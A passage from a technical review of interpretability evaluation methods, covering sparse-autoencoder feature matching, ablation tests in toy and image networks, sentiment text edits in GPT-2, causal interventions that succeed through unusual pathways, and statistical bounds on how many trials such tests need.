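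One in seven is 14%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 58%. "Never fired" is also weaker evidence here, because a feature that fires on 30% of suitable prompts would fail to fire on all eight about 6% of the time. Bal recorded activations only at each prompt's last token, so a feature that responds to the word "beekeeping" mid-sentence could appear not to fire. Among the seven matches, median ablation specificity was only 1.6, compared with 134 in the good toy autoencoder. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might have several meanings, or the estimated directions might share something unrelated to their topics.

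The opposite-sign problem could occur in real models, because some of their concepts seem to have two sides. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that an autoencoder without negative activations must either split such a concept between two features or lose one side. They trained autoencoders that allow negative values and found a feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that frequently active features in ordinary autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 tend to form nearly opposite pairs, with one feature for each side. Matching that respects sign should then find a feature for either side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) predicts such pairs only for variables active more than half the time, so the opposite-sign problem may be more likely for rarer two-sided concepts.

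How often the problem occurs depends on how the concepts are arranged. Bal's network had to fit 22 concepts into eight dimensions, which encouraged pairs of concepts to take opposite directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the much larger artificial dataset used in Chanin's audit, and this dataset reproduces several known behaviours of language-model autoencoders. Its directions are random, so almost none should be opposites, and the same audit on this dataset would probably find few silent features of this kind. The toy result proves that a near-perfect match can fail an ablation test, but its 9% and 17% figures are not estimates for language models.

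*InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known internal mechanisms, uses toy networks as a minimum standard, on the grounds that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on large models. This is reasonable when the failure comes from the method itself, as with Bal's sign error, but less convincing when it depends on an arrangement in the toy network that large models may not share.

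### Known concepts in trained image models

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) built the concepts into the data instead of the network. They drew images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, three of them already trained on other images, each with a simple classifier on top to name the class.

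The networks did well on three tests. They classified about 98% of new images correctly, including pairs that differed in only one concept. Small probes trained to recognise a concept in some classes also recognised it in classes they had not seen, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version. Removing the direction that best distinguished the layouts reduced the accuracy of layout probes to about chance and left the accuracy of shape and outline probes mostly unchanged.

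In the causal test, the researchers removed the same direction and tested whether the classifier could still identify the class. If the classifier relied on that direction for layout, its accuracy in distinguishing horizontal, vertical and ring arrangements should have fallen to chance, or one in three. All five networks stayed far above chance. Removing more directions harmed every concept, including those the researchers wanted to keep.

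Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier may use a different part of the representation from the probes, and acknowledge that their ablation method may be at fault. But the ablation must have been incomplete, because the classifier sees only the altered representation and could not identify layouts above chance unless some information about layout remained. The result therefore isn't evidence that the networks ignore layout. In a language model, where the correct answer may not depend on the labelled concept, an ablation that had no effect would be much harder to interpret.

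This experiment tested directions chosen by a probe, not single units or written labels. The researchers also knew which concepts determined the right answer but not how the networks represented them, so they couldn't check whether they had removed the right direction.

### Text pairs with a known cause

For a real language model, an experimenter can make one small edit whose effect is easy to predict. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 small and film reviews. They took sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deleted it, or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then measured

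gap = score of "wonderful" − score of "awful"

as the next word. Deleting a positive word should lower the gap, and adding one should raise it.

Before any intervention inside the model, the gap moved in the right direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions, where guessing would give 50%. A test of a "positive sentiment" feature that used this gap would therefore have a noisy measure, and some failures would come from the measure rather than the label. Running such pairs first takes little compute and would reveal this noise.

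The researchers also checked whether attribution methods, which estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction, could identify the sparse-autoencoder features that the edit had changed. The best methods ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time for additions, but 52% of the time for deletions, about the same as guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The edit's position may also matter, because they read activations at the last token and an added clause always comes at the end.

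They then ablated features in the edited sentences and compared the effects with the attributions. The correlation was 0.54 for additions but 0.25 for deletions. Part of this gap may have the same cause as Bal's zero effects. After "wonderful" is deleted, a feature that responds to it may be inactive, in which case ablating the feature changes nothing. Ablating the feature in the original sentence would be a better test.

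### Passing a causal test for the wrong reason

A causal test can also accept a wrong explanation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but can switch on when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. The researchers can turn the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention depended on them.

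They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to swap, on prompts where the model chooses between "he" and "she". When the search ran with the planted pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successful swaps got most of their effect from those pathways. These figures exclude a version of the pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range. These swaps gave the predicted answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on normal text.

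The researchers built the pathways to be easy to trigger, so these percentages don't show how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons going outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on singular and plural verbs depended on this when the search had to avoid the most likely directions. Testing one unit with a fixed label should be less risky than searching for a direction, because the experimenter has fewer chances to find an accidental route. Strong amplification is still a concern because it can push a unit well beyond its normal values.

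Liu and Chen check a successful intervention by repeating it while keeping later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably came from unusual activity. This check identified most false successes when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. Measuring how far the altered activations were from normal ones was no substitute, because on the "he" and "she" prompts false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

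### How many interventions are enough

Even a sound test gives an uncertain result if it uses only a few prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to put a bound on this error. The experimenter first specifies the population of inputs and interventions that the claim covers, and gives each trial a score between 0 and 1. For a swap, the score could be 1 if the predicted answer appears and 0 otherwise. After n random trials, the measured average differs from the true average by at most

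√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 100 trials the margin is 0.14, and a margin of 0.05 takes 738 trials.

This holds only if the experimenter chooses n in advance. Someone who checks after every trial and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the allowed error among all possible stopping points, using

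δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

in place of δ. These values add up to δ over all n, so the bound remains valid whenever the experimenter stops. The price is a wider margin, which at 738 trials is 0.11 instead of 0.05.

A second method needs fewer trials when the scores vary little. For each possible true average m, it tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20. In a test of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, restoring their normal activations recovered an average of 97% of the model's preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 trials to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

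Testing many labels requires stricter bounds, because some will do well by luck. With 1,000 labels, dividing δ by 1,000 keeps the chance of any error at 5%, but raises the number of trials needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to about 2,120 per label. An experimenter may also want to focus on cases that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by giving over-sampled cases less weight, so the average still describes the original population. In the paper's direct comparisons, though, plain random sampling usually reached a conclusion in fewer trials.

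The bound accounts only for sampling error. It can't correct a poor measure or an incomplete ablation, and it applies only to the population the experimenter specified. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a reduced version of an image network agreed with the original on 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, more trials on Bal's two autoencoders would measure each feature's firing rate more precisely, but estimating how often training produces silent features would require training many more autoencoders.
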